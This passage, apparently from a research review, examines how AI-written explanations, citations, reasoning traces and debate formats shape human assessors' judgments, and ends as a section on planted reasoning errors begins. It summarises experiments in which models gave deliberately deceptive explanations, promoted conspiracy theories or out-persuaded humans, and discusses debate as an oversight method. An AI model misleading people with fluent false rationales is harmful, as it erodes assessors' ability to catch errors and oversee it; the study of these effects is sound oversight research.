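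The model can influence evidence too, since the model or a search system chooses what to show. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that this selection can be useful, because search results improved accuracy only when selected quotations accompanied them. The researchers also suggest that the quotations may often have been sound even where the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them. If so, the assistant was better at finding evidence than at interpreting it, and people did best when they interpreted it themselves.

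Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar pattern in a different task. Participants checked details that a model had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and a third had an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Participants worked faster with the paragraphs or the explanations than with the full article. Those given the paragraphs were about as accurate as those given the article, but those given explanations accepted more answers and caught fewer errors.

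In this study, Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer even if it was wrong, which probably made its explanations more misleading than those of an assistant that is free to disagree. The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead, and they kept those explanations. They also found preliminary signs that over-reliance was worse for complex answers, and suggest that the full article may be safer for these.

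### Whether people open the sources

Readers can compare an answer with its source only if they open the link. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and 45 opened at least one on every question that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no links. People who open links may be more careful, so we can't attribute the whole difference to what they read.

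Outside experiments, people rarely click on sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Google's AI-written summaries appeared on about 18% of their searches, and people clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to those pages. But these people were looking for information for themselves, and many of their searches may not have needed checking.

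Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, used a task closer to assessment work. They asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but the click rate was only about 12%. They more often hovered over a reference to see a preview. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that asking people to judge accuracy isn't enough to make them open sources.

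The results are very different when the task includes the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers evaluated an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. They could click to open two evidence passages in the same window. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim and only three never opened any.

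Most participants also named the evidence as their most useful source of information. They used it less when they had an explanation, though they turned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This gives little protection against a wrong explanation that seems sound. The task may also account for part of the high rate of evidence use, because participants had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or call for more research, and had little else to consult. No study here compared external links with passages in the same window under otherwise equal conditions. Still, the difference is large enough that a project should put the relevant passage on the assessor's screen rather than rely on them to follow a link.

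Even when people can see the evidence, it may not change what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links individual claims in a model's answers about research papers to supporting evidence. The study's 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but how much they relied on its answers did not change significantly. Time pressure may be one reason, since several participants edited the answers very little.

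### When the evidence is slow, incomplete or wrong

A person working at the speeds in Si and colleagues' experiment could check about 59 claims an hour with explanations and 24 with paragraphs. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, every form of help increased the time per sentence, and search results alone took the longest. An assistant that supplies evidence can therefore make assessors more accurate without saving them time.

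Retrieval can also miss evidence, and a reader may not notice. The ten paragraphs retrieved for each claim in Si and colleagues' study contained every sentence needed to check it in 81.5% of cases, and at least one such sentence in 93%. When something was missing, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and people who had help became less accurate too. One participant accepted a false claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times, even though, by the participant's account, the paragraphs mentioned only a couple of tours. When a fact is missing, it is hard to know whether the claim is false or the search failed to find the right page.

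Citations can also be unreliable. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) assessed 761,495 citations in answers from ten models with web search and rated 30.6% of them as distorting their source. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran a detector of AI-written text on pages that AI search engines cited, and the detector flagged about 16% of them. Such detectors make mistakes, and a page written by AI may be accurate. But if the page repeats another model's error, an assessor who carefully compares the claim with the page will find that they agree.

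Kim and colleagues' links were all real and mostly led to accurate pages, so their results probably show links at their best. Even so, when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although their accuracy was still only 32%. Bad links might raise confidence just as much without improving accuracy.

Software can stop an assistant from inventing quotations, the crudest of these faults. Jain and colleagues' system checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results. The assistant could still quote a sentence out of context or choose an unreliable page, and the assessor would have to read more of the page to find out.

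## News headlines with deliberately false explanations

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, separated the effect of an AI's reasons from the effect of its verdicts, which Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment with ChatGPT could not do. In a pre-registered experiment, 589 Americans rated news headlines before and after an AI system called each one true or false. Of these, 289 saw only the verdicts and 300 also saw reasons for them. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong, so comparing the two groups shows whether a false verdict misleads people more when it comes with a false reason.

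Danry and colleagues used GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, to generate explanations of why each of 28 headlines was true and why it was false. Many of the headlines were from spring 2022. The researchers selected one explanation for each side. Participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), which gave 11,780 final ratings.

### What the false reasons added

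The averages after feedback in this table are calculated from the published regression. The starting ratings are estimated from the average size of people's revisions, on the assumption that random assignment made them similar across conditions.

| Feedback | False headlines | Change | True headlines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | about 2.0 | | about 3.3 | |
| Correct verdict | 1.68 | −0.3 | 3.62 | +0.4 |
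| Correct verdict with reasons | 1.61 | −0.4 | 3.77 | +0.5 |
| False verdict | 2.39 | +0.4 | 2.61 | −0.7 |
| False verdict with reasons | 2.64 | +0.7 | 2.36 | −0.9 |

Adding false reasons to a false verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.25 points and lowered belief in true ones by 0.25. The verdict itself had a larger effect. Compared with a correct verdict, a false one without reasons raised the ratings of false headlines by 0.71 and lowered those of true headlines by 1.01. People still rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones after a false verdict alone, but they rated the false ones higher when the verdict came with false reasons.

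Danry and colleagues report larger figures for the added effect, 0.32 and −0.72. These are interaction terms from the regression, not changes in the ratings. The 0.32 is the effect of adding reasons to a false verdict minus the effect of adding them to a correct one, and the −0.72 is how much that difference changes between true and false headlines. Both terms are statistically significant, but the paper doesn't test the two quarter-point changes directly.

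The paper also concludes that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people revised their ratings more after reading the deceptive ones. This comparison was not pre-registered, and it does not account for how far the ratings could move. False headlines started at about 2.0, only one point from the bottom of the scale. Honest explanations moved these ratings almost 40% of the way to the bottom, while deceptive ones moved them a little over 20% of the way to the top. For true headlines, honest explanations moved ratings about 30% of the way to the top, and deceptive ones moved them about 40% of the way to the bottom. By this measure, deceptive explanations had the stronger effect only on true headlines.

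In a parallel experiment, 610 people rated trivia statements, and adding false reasons to a false verdict had no significant further effect. The verdict alone moved ratings by 1.19 points for false statements and 1.38 for true ones, more than it had for headlines. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), who report both experiments in the preprint *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and so don't need reasons to be convinced. Participants also said they knew less about the false trivia statements than about the false headlines, so they may simply have taken the AI's word.

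"Honest" here means only that the verdict was correct. In one honest explanation, the model correctly rejected the statement that the radius is a leg bone, but hallucinated that the femur, which is the thigh bone, is in the lower leg.

### Invalid arguments and false premises

Danry and colleagues also classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. An explanation is valid if the verdict must be right whenever the stated reasons are true. For the true headline "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland", the deceptive explanation was that Biden had never visited troops in Poland, but had visited troops in Germany who might be sent there. This argument is valid, because the headline would be false if Biden had never visited troops in Poland, but its premise is false. Readers can't find the error by checking the logic, so they need to know from another source that he made the visit.

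If the explanation had mentioned only the troops in Germany, the argument would be invalid, because someone can visit troops in both countries. A reader could notice this without knowing anything about Biden's travels.

A fluent hallucinated rationale is hard to catch when the model invents a fact and the verdict follows from it. Careful reading doesn't reveal the error because the sentences are consistent with each other. This fits the finding that people who check facts without sources mostly catch self-contradictory explanations. To catch a false premise, they need prior knowledge or evidence on the screen.

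The experiment provides some support for this distinction. People rated false headlines lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid, by about 0.23 points as calculated from the regression (p = 0.02 for the interaction term). For true headlines, validity made no significant difference (p = 0.13).

However, each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations came with different headlines. According to the list of materials in the preprint, seven of the eleven false headlines had invalid explanations, including those claiming that Dick Cheney was hanged at Guantánamo Bay and that Biden's administration asked Trump to hand over the nuclear codes. One of the four with valid explanations claimed that Elon Musk offered to buy Facebook and delete it, which is easier to believe. People may therefore have rejected the headline rather than the argument. A better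 test would give the same headline a valid explanation for some readers and an invalid one for others. The published analysis also lists all 11,780 ratings, although the text says that it used only ratings made with explanations.

Logical validity is also a very strict standard. For a true headline about Biden's falling approval ratings, the deceptive explanation said that conservative groups had paid for the poll. Even if they had, the headline could still be true, so the argument is invalid. But a sensible reader who believed it would trust the poll less. This may partly explain why invalid arguments worked as well as valid ones against true headlines.

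The preprint also reports a looser measure, in which GPT-4 estimated how likely the public would be to think that each stated reason was true and that it supported the verdict. People moved further towards the false verdict when GPT-4 rated the reasons as more likely to seem supportive, whether the headline was true or false. Its estimates of how true the reasons would seem were not significantly related to the shift. This is weak evidence, since it comes from an after-the-fact analysis of 28 explanations and relies on a model's estimates of readers' views, but it suggests that people respond more to whether reasons fit the verdict than to whether the reasons are true.

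### Knowledge, reasoning ability and trust

Danry and colleagues tested three traits that might protect a reader. One was reasoning ability, which they measured with three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Earlier research had found that people who do well on this test are better at identifying false news. In this study, the score made no significant difference to the effect of false verdicts, with or without reasons. Three questions are a rough measure, so the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

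People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by false verdicts given without reasons, but the added effect of giving reasons did not significantly depend on trust. Sceptical readers may therefore be better at resisting a false verdict without being better at resisting the argument for it. Participants answered the trust questions after the task, so being convinced by the AI may also have raised their trust in it.

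People who rated their own knowledge of a topic one standard deviation above average believed false headlines slightly less than average, even after reading deceptive explanations. Adding up all the relevant terms, their ratings were about 0.05 points lower than average with deceptive explanations and 0.16 points lower with a false verdict and no explanation. Deceptive explanations therefore removed most of a small advantage. Danry and colleagues instead report that self-rated knowledge went with greater belief in false headlines when people read deceptive explanations, and suggest overconfidence as a cause, but the 0.18 they cite is another interaction term, not the total effect.

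When true headlines received a false verdict, people who considered themselves more knowledgeable still gave higher, more accurate ratings, by 0.30 points when the verdict came without reasons and 0.21 points when it came with them. These results don't show how real expertise would affect ratings, because the experiment didn't test what people knew.

### Persuasion by newer models

GPT-3 is a poor guide to how persuasive current models can be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against people in 18,978 text conversations. In the experiments on British policy questions, the models shifted opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, shifted them by 8.3 points.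 The models also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, the models did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The limit cut checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". An automated system checked the claims, and its mistakes would weaken any correlation, but people evidently had trouble recognising false premises here too.

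Being false doesn't appear to make a claim more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that inaccurate claims added no significant persuasive effect once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) likewise found that GPT-4o could raise or lower people's belief in a conspiracy theory about equally well. Each participant was asked about a theory they were unsure of, nearly always a false one. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. People rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than those against it.

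Costello and colleagues then told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Belief still rose when it argued for the theory, but by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while its arguments against the theory were about as effective as before. It still made some false claims, so true but misleading arguments may not explain all of the remaining rise. In the two experiments without this instruction, a second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level. This suggests that a correction can undo an assessor's mistaken belief if someone finds the error.

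Opinions on policy have no answer key, and an assessor usually reads a fixed text instead of having a conversation. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, came closer to assessment work. They paid people for correct answers to a quiz while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to steer them towards the right or the wrong option:

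| Persuader | Followed to right answers | Followed to wrong answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.31 | −0.55 |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 1.42 | −0.33 |

The calculated values of d' are similar, while *c* is lower with Claude. This means Claude mainly made people readier to agree, as rationale A did in the first section. Claude's influence declined over the ten questions, but human persuaders' influence did not. Assessors who judge hundreds of items might also grow more cautious. However, Claude's arguments were meant to mislead people on about half of the questions, and assessors have fewer chances to learn from a model that is wrong less often.

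### From deliberate to ordinary errors

The high rate of false verdicts also limits what the headline experiment can tell us about ordinary evaluation. We can make a rough adjustment by assuming that each kind of explanation keeps its effect at any error rate. Adding reasons to a correct verdict moved ratings of true headlines 0.15 points towards the truth, and adding them to a false verdict moved these ratings 0.25 points away. Reasons therefore help on average if the model is right about a share *m* of true headlines such that

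$$0.15m > 0.25(1-m), \quad \text{that is, when } m > 0.63.$$

The threshold is 0.78 for false headlines, where reasons for a correct verdict added only 0.07. Many current models would exceed both thresholds on easy material, but the harm would still occur when they are wrong, and those are the errors a human check is supposed to find.

A model's unintended errors may be harder or easier to catch than these deliberately false explanations. Danry and colleagues made GPT-3 argue for falsehoods whether or not a plausible case existed, and some of the results were clumsy. Unintended mistakes are more likely on items where the evidence is confusing, and that evidence may confuse the assessor too. But the researchers also filtered GPT-3's output for relevance and repetition, which ordinary output may not go through.

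*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) examines a model's unintended errors. The model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The fact-checks lowered belief in true headlines that the model had mislabelled as false, and raised belief in false headlines when the model was unsure about them. Fact-checks written by people did improve discernment. These results support the view that fact-checks can do harm without deliberate deception, but the study did not separate the effect of the model's reasons from that of its verdicts.

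Trained assessors might do better than Danry and colleagues' online participants because they know the subject, have instructions and can look things up, but the experiment didn't include any. It did use a common safeguard, which was to have everyone record a rating before seeing the AI's feedback. The slider stayed at that rating unless they moved it. False verdicts still changed their answers, and false reasons changed them further. Recording a rating first doesn't give assessors the fact they need to reject a false premise.

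## Exam problems the reader cannot solve

Assessors can sometimes look up a missing fact that would expose a false premise. To check an answer to a hard mathematics or physics problem, they would usually have to solve the problem themselves. Palod and colleagues studied high-school graduates who couldn't do that. They showed the graduates answers by DeepSeek's R1 model to problems from JEEBench, a test set based on the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, and asked whether each answer was correct.

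High-school graduates can follow much of the model's explanation but usually can't check the result, so the experiment shows how an explanation changes a reader's judgment when the reader has little other evidence. People who can solve the problem compare the model's answer with their own, so the explanation makes little difference to them, and people who have never seen an integral can't follow it at all. Assessors are in the same position as the graduates when they grade model output beyond their own expertise.

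Each participant judged R1's answers to eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, of which four answers were correct and four incorrect. Four of the problems were the same for everyone. Participants earned three dollars plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, and the study took about 20 minutes. There were five groups of about 25 people. One group saw only R1's answer. Each of the other four also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc explanation in favour of the answer, or a two-sided explanation.

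### One integral explained in four ways

One of the problems asks for the value of

$$I=\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx,$$

and R1 correctly chose π²/4 − 2 from four options. The solution depends on a symmetry. Replacing *x* with −*x* leaves *x*² cos *x* unchanged but turns 1/(1 + *eˣ*) into *eˣ*/(1 + *eˣ*). These two fractions add up to 1, so adding the two versions of the integral gives 2*I* = ∫ *x*² cos *x* dx, which is a routine exercise in integration by parts.

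In the trace, R1 states this property tentatively, derives it, raises the possibility that it is not always valid and derives it again. A separate model wrote the summary, which just states the property and gives the result of "the necessary calculations". The explanation in favour is a tidy derivation.

The two-sided explanation gives a shorter derivation and then lists reasons the answer might be wrong. Someone could misapply the symmetry property or forget a factor of ½. If one of the intermediate integrals came out as −1 instead of 1, the answer would be π²/4 + 2. These statements are true, but none identifies a mistake in R1's solution, so a reader who can't do the integration can't use them to tell whether the answer is right.

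None of the four texts includes a much easier check. Between −π/2 and π/2, *x*² cos *x* never exceeds 0.55, and dividing it by 1 + *eˣ* makes it smaller. The interval is about 3.14 long, so the integral must be less than 1.8. This rules out every option except R1's answer of about 0.47, since the other three are about 4.5, 5.1 and 14.7. Many readers who couldn't solve the problem could follow this argument, which makes it the kind of verifiable explanation that Fok and Weld recommend.

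### What the readers accepted

The table gives the percentages Palod and colleagues report, with d' and *c* calculated from them. "False trust" is the paper's term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
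| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

We can check these acceptance rates against another of the paper's tables, which gives only recall (the acceptance of right answers, *H*) and accuracy, *A*. Since half the answers were wrong, the acceptance of wrong answers is

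$$F = 1 + H - 2A.$$

By this arithmetic, readers who saw only the answer accepted about 61% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones. The corresponding figures were about 76% and 55% with the trace, 65% and 52% with the summary, 75% and 58% with the explanation in favour, and 68% and 47% with the two-sided explanation. These differ slightly from the first table, probably because the second table covers one person fewer in most groups.

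Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided explanation helps them tell right from wrong. Their figures don't support this conclusion for traces. Readers with a trace accepted 15 percentage points more right answers than readers with only the answer, but almost the same share of wrong ones. Their d' was 0.57, slightly higher than with the two-sided explanation. The conclusion fits the explanation in favour of the answer better, because that explanation raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though acceptance of wrong answers rose by only about four points.

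All four texts reduced false trust compared with the answer alone, although the paper also says that only the two-sided explanation did. A footnote acknowledges that all four did and attributes this to readers' limited knowledge of the subject. But the study was designed for these readers, and without a text they were barely better than chance.

False trust is also an awkward measure of what a text does, because it can fall without readers catching any more errors. If the model is right on a share *m* of answers, then

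$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-m)F}{mH+(1-m)F}.$$

Traces reduced false trust from 47.3% to 41.9% almost entirely by raising *H*. Under the formula, false trust also depends on the share of answers that are right. If 90% of the answers had been right and acceptance rates had stayed the same, false trust would have been about 9% with the answer alone and 7% with the trace.

The reported percentages are consistent with 24 people in each of the answer-only and two-sided groups, and 192 judgments per group. On those figures, each group accepted 110 answers. Readers given only the answer accepted 58 right answers and 52 wrong ones, while those given the two-sided explanation accepted 65 right and 45 wrong. The two-sided explanation therefore seems to have helped readers choose which answers to accept without making them more willing to accept answers in general, but the difference is only seven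 more right answers accepted and seven fewer wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest with the two-sided explanation, though the summary also lowered it slightly.

### What 25 people per group can show

Palod and colleagues compared each of the other groups with the two-sided group in a regression that allowed for differences between people and between problems. Two of their twelve comparisons of judgments were statistically significant. People who saw only the answer had 0.72 times the two-sided group's odds of judging correctly (p = 0.032), and people who saw the explanation in favour had 1.73 times its odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017). The two-sided group did not accept significantly fewer wrong answers than the answer-only group (p = 0.156) or the trace group (p = 0.139).

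One of the paper's main claims compares traces with the answer alone, but the paper doesn't report a test of that comparison. In its regression, the odds of a correct judgment with a trace were 1.01 times those with a two-sided explanation, so traces improved accuracy over the answer alone about as much as two-sided explanations did.

Both significant results are weaker than they look. Palod and colleagues also give confidence intervals for the simple differences between groups, and the intervals for both results include zero. The interval for the difference in accuracy between the two-sided explanation and the answer alone runs from −2.6 to 17.0 percentage points. The other interval compares how often people accepted wrong answers with the explanation in favour and with the two-sided one. The regression's intervals are narrower than I would expect from this number of judgments, even if all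 of them were independent. The paper doesn't mention correcting for multiple comparisons.

With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 20 points. Detecting the seven-point difference between the two-sided explanation and the answer alone would take about 180 people per group. The d' values are equally uncertain. The standard error of a difference between two groups is about 0.26, so neither traces nor two-sided explanations are clearly better than the answer alone, and we can't tell from the data which of the two is better.

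### Readers' familiarity with the problem

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Their accuracy in judging R1's answers was as follows:

| Shown with the answer | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
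| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Explanation in favour | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for readers who can't solve the problem, partly because these explanations led such readers to accept fewer wrong answers than summaries did. But the trace gave these readers the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust. The two-sided explanation did best among readers who thought they might solve the problem with more time, perhaps because they knew enough to judge whether an objection applied.

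Readers who said they knew the solution did worse with a two-sided explanation than with no text. This result is plausible, because a list of possible mistakes could make someone doubt a solution they had found themselves. But the paper doesn't give the number of judgments in each cell, and 61.5% could be as few as 8 correct out of 13, so I wouldn't rely on any single figure in the first column.

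### Explanations that readers found helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They found 83% of explanations in favour helpful, compared with 72.4% of two-sided explanations, 64% of summaries and 56.5% of traces. Participants found explanations in favour helpful most often, although these could have played no part in producing the answer.

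The paper reports acceptance and accuracy separately for texts that readers did and didn't find helpful. From these percentages we can reconstruct the number of answers accepted:

| | Found helpful: right accepted | Found helpful: wrong accepted | Not helpful: right accepted | Not helpful: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |
| Summary of the trace | 55 of 66 | 44 of 62 | 11 of 34 | 7 of 38 |
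| Explanation in favour | 66 of 84 | 49 of 82 | 8 of 16 | 9 of 18 |
| Two-sided explanation | 53 of 73 | 30 of 66 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 30 |

When readers found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, including 84% of the wrong ones. When they didn't, they accepted 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. Traces therefore improved readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones mostly in cases where readers found the trace unhelpful. Repeated attempts and reversals in a trace may be signs that the model is struggling, which a tidy post-hoc explanation would hide.

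This part of the evidence supports Palod and colleagues' concern about persuasive traces better than their overall figures do, and it gives some support to two-sided explanations. Readers who found two-sided explanations helpful accepted 73% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, while readers who didn't were at chance. But participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, and someone who had already decided that R1 was wrong may have called the trace unhelpful for that reason. We therefore can't tell whether finding a trace helpful influenced the judgment or resulted from it.

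### One model advocate or two

A two-sided explanation is a short version of debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. The hope is that a false argument is harder to maintain when an opponent can attack it. Researchers usually compare debate with a single advocate, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a single advocate.

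*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known positive result. People answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. GPT-4-Turbo had the full story and argued for one of two answers over three rounds, either alone or against another copy of itself. Both formats had the same 900-word limit. In the main test, 21 trained judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with two advocates and 78% with one, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

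Judges could ask questions in some debates and only read a finished transcript in others. Their accuracy was the same in both, so assessors may lose little accuracy by only reading a fixed text.

Unlike Palod and colleagues' readers, these judges had software that checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified if it matched, so they could rely on the quoted words without trusting either advocate. In a survey of 16 judges, 81% said they mostly relied on quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations in a test with model judges, accuracy fell because advocates for wrong answers could lie more easily. The researchers expect debate to be useful only where advocates can supply verifiable evidence.

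In their analysis of mistakes, 74% of the wrong judgments made with a single advocate happened because the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of an advocate for the wrong answer. The advocate had quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and left out those that refuted it. A judge who saw no contrary evidence couldn't tell whether there was none or the advocate was hiding it. In a debate, an opposing advocate can quote the missing passages. When judges still went wrong in debates, the advocate for the right answer had chosen poor quotations in two-thirds of cases.

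### Debates without a hidden text

Later studies tested debate on questions about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from one or two copies of GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. Half the judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptics. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when judges heard from two copies and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% when they heard from one.

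The paper's breakdown of the sessions shows that the small change with one advocate is the net result of large shifts in both directions. When the advocate was right, the share of judges on its side rose from 62% to 84%. When it was wrong, the share rose from 39% to 63%. The calculated d' barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.67, while *c* fell from about −0.01 to −0.66. A single advocate thus had almost the same effect as rationale A in the first section. About half the judges who started with the right answer gave it up after hearing an advocate argue against it.

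Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave the advocates no hidden text. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person read only one exchange. The results of the three studies are:

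| Study | One advocate: accuracy before and after | Two advocates: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

For Khan and colleagues, "before" refers to people who judged without a transcript, not to an earlier judgment by the same people.

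Carro and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement with two advocates (p = 0.028), but final accuracy was still low, at 57.6%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would put that accuracy only about one and a half standard errors above chance. The group also started well below 50%, so its accuracy would be expected to rise even if everyone ended up guessing at random. The difference in final accuracy between two advocates and one is not much larger than its standard error. The benefit might also carry over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that increase was not statistically significant.

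A single advocate helped judges in Khan and colleagues' study but not in the other two. Khan's judges knew nothing about the stories, so even an advocate for the wrong answer gave them genuine passages to work with. When people already had beliefs about a claim, the advocate mostly moved their judgments towards the side it argued for.

### When the case against an answer helps

Opposing arguments improve discrimination only if they differ in some recognisable way between right and wrong answers. Bayes' rule makes this precise. After reading a text, a reader's odds that the answer is right should be

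$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{text})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

A warning that someone might misapply a symmetry property could appear beside any solution that uses one. If the warning is equally likely to appear with right and wrong answers, the last fraction is 1 and the reader should not change their mind. A reader who becomes more doubtful anyway will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. GPT-4o's arguments about common-sense questions similarly led people to lower their ratings of both. Suppose instead, with invented figures, that the text identifies a specific contradiction in 40% of wrong answers and, mistakenly, in 10% of right ones. A reader who gave the answer a 50% chance of being right should lower that to 20% on seeing such an objection.

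The writer has to know more than the reader to produce objections of this kind. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at classifying answers. When an exam problem defeats one strong model, another model asked why the answer might be wrong may miss the actual mistake, in which case it will list possible ones instead. The prompt for the two-sided explanation called for up to 250 words on each side and gave the model no option to report that it had found no error. With that option, an empty case against the answer would be informative.

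The reader also needs a way to judge the objection, such as the verified quotations in Khan and colleagues' experiment. For an exam problem, the reader could check the answer numerically, for example against the upper limit on the integral, or substitute it back into the original equation. An objection could also name the step it disputes, so that the reader would have to check only one line instead of a whole solution, although people may still fail to recognise a faulty step.

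Debate also lets each side reply. The supporting half of the two-sided text about the integral was just a derivation, and nothing after the objections pointed out that R1 had not forgotten the factor of ½. A one-sentence reply would have removed that objection for readers who could find the factor in the solution. But Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of mistaken judgments in debates, the advocate for the right answer had failed to respond adequately to its opponent.

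The choice of format may matter more as models become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that model judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as single advocates did. This favours showing both sides as models improve, though the advantage may have limits. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but success in all four fell as the supervised system became stronger relative to its overseer.

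Full debates are also slow. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes per claim, while Palod and colleagues allowed about 2.5 minutes per exam problem. A project labeling thousands of items could reserve debates for the items assessors disagree on, plus a random sample of the rest.

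## Reasoning chains with planted errors

Palod and colleagues asked readers whether R1's answers were right, but not whether the accompanying text was sound. Park and colleagues, who distinguish hallucination, contradiction and omission, asked about the text itself in an experiment published in November 2025 and later revised. They had 800 American crowdworkers each read one chain of thought about a moral question and say whether they noticed an error in the reasoning. The researchers had planted an error in most of the chains, so the answers directly measure how often readers catch a false rationale.

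### How the errors got into the chains

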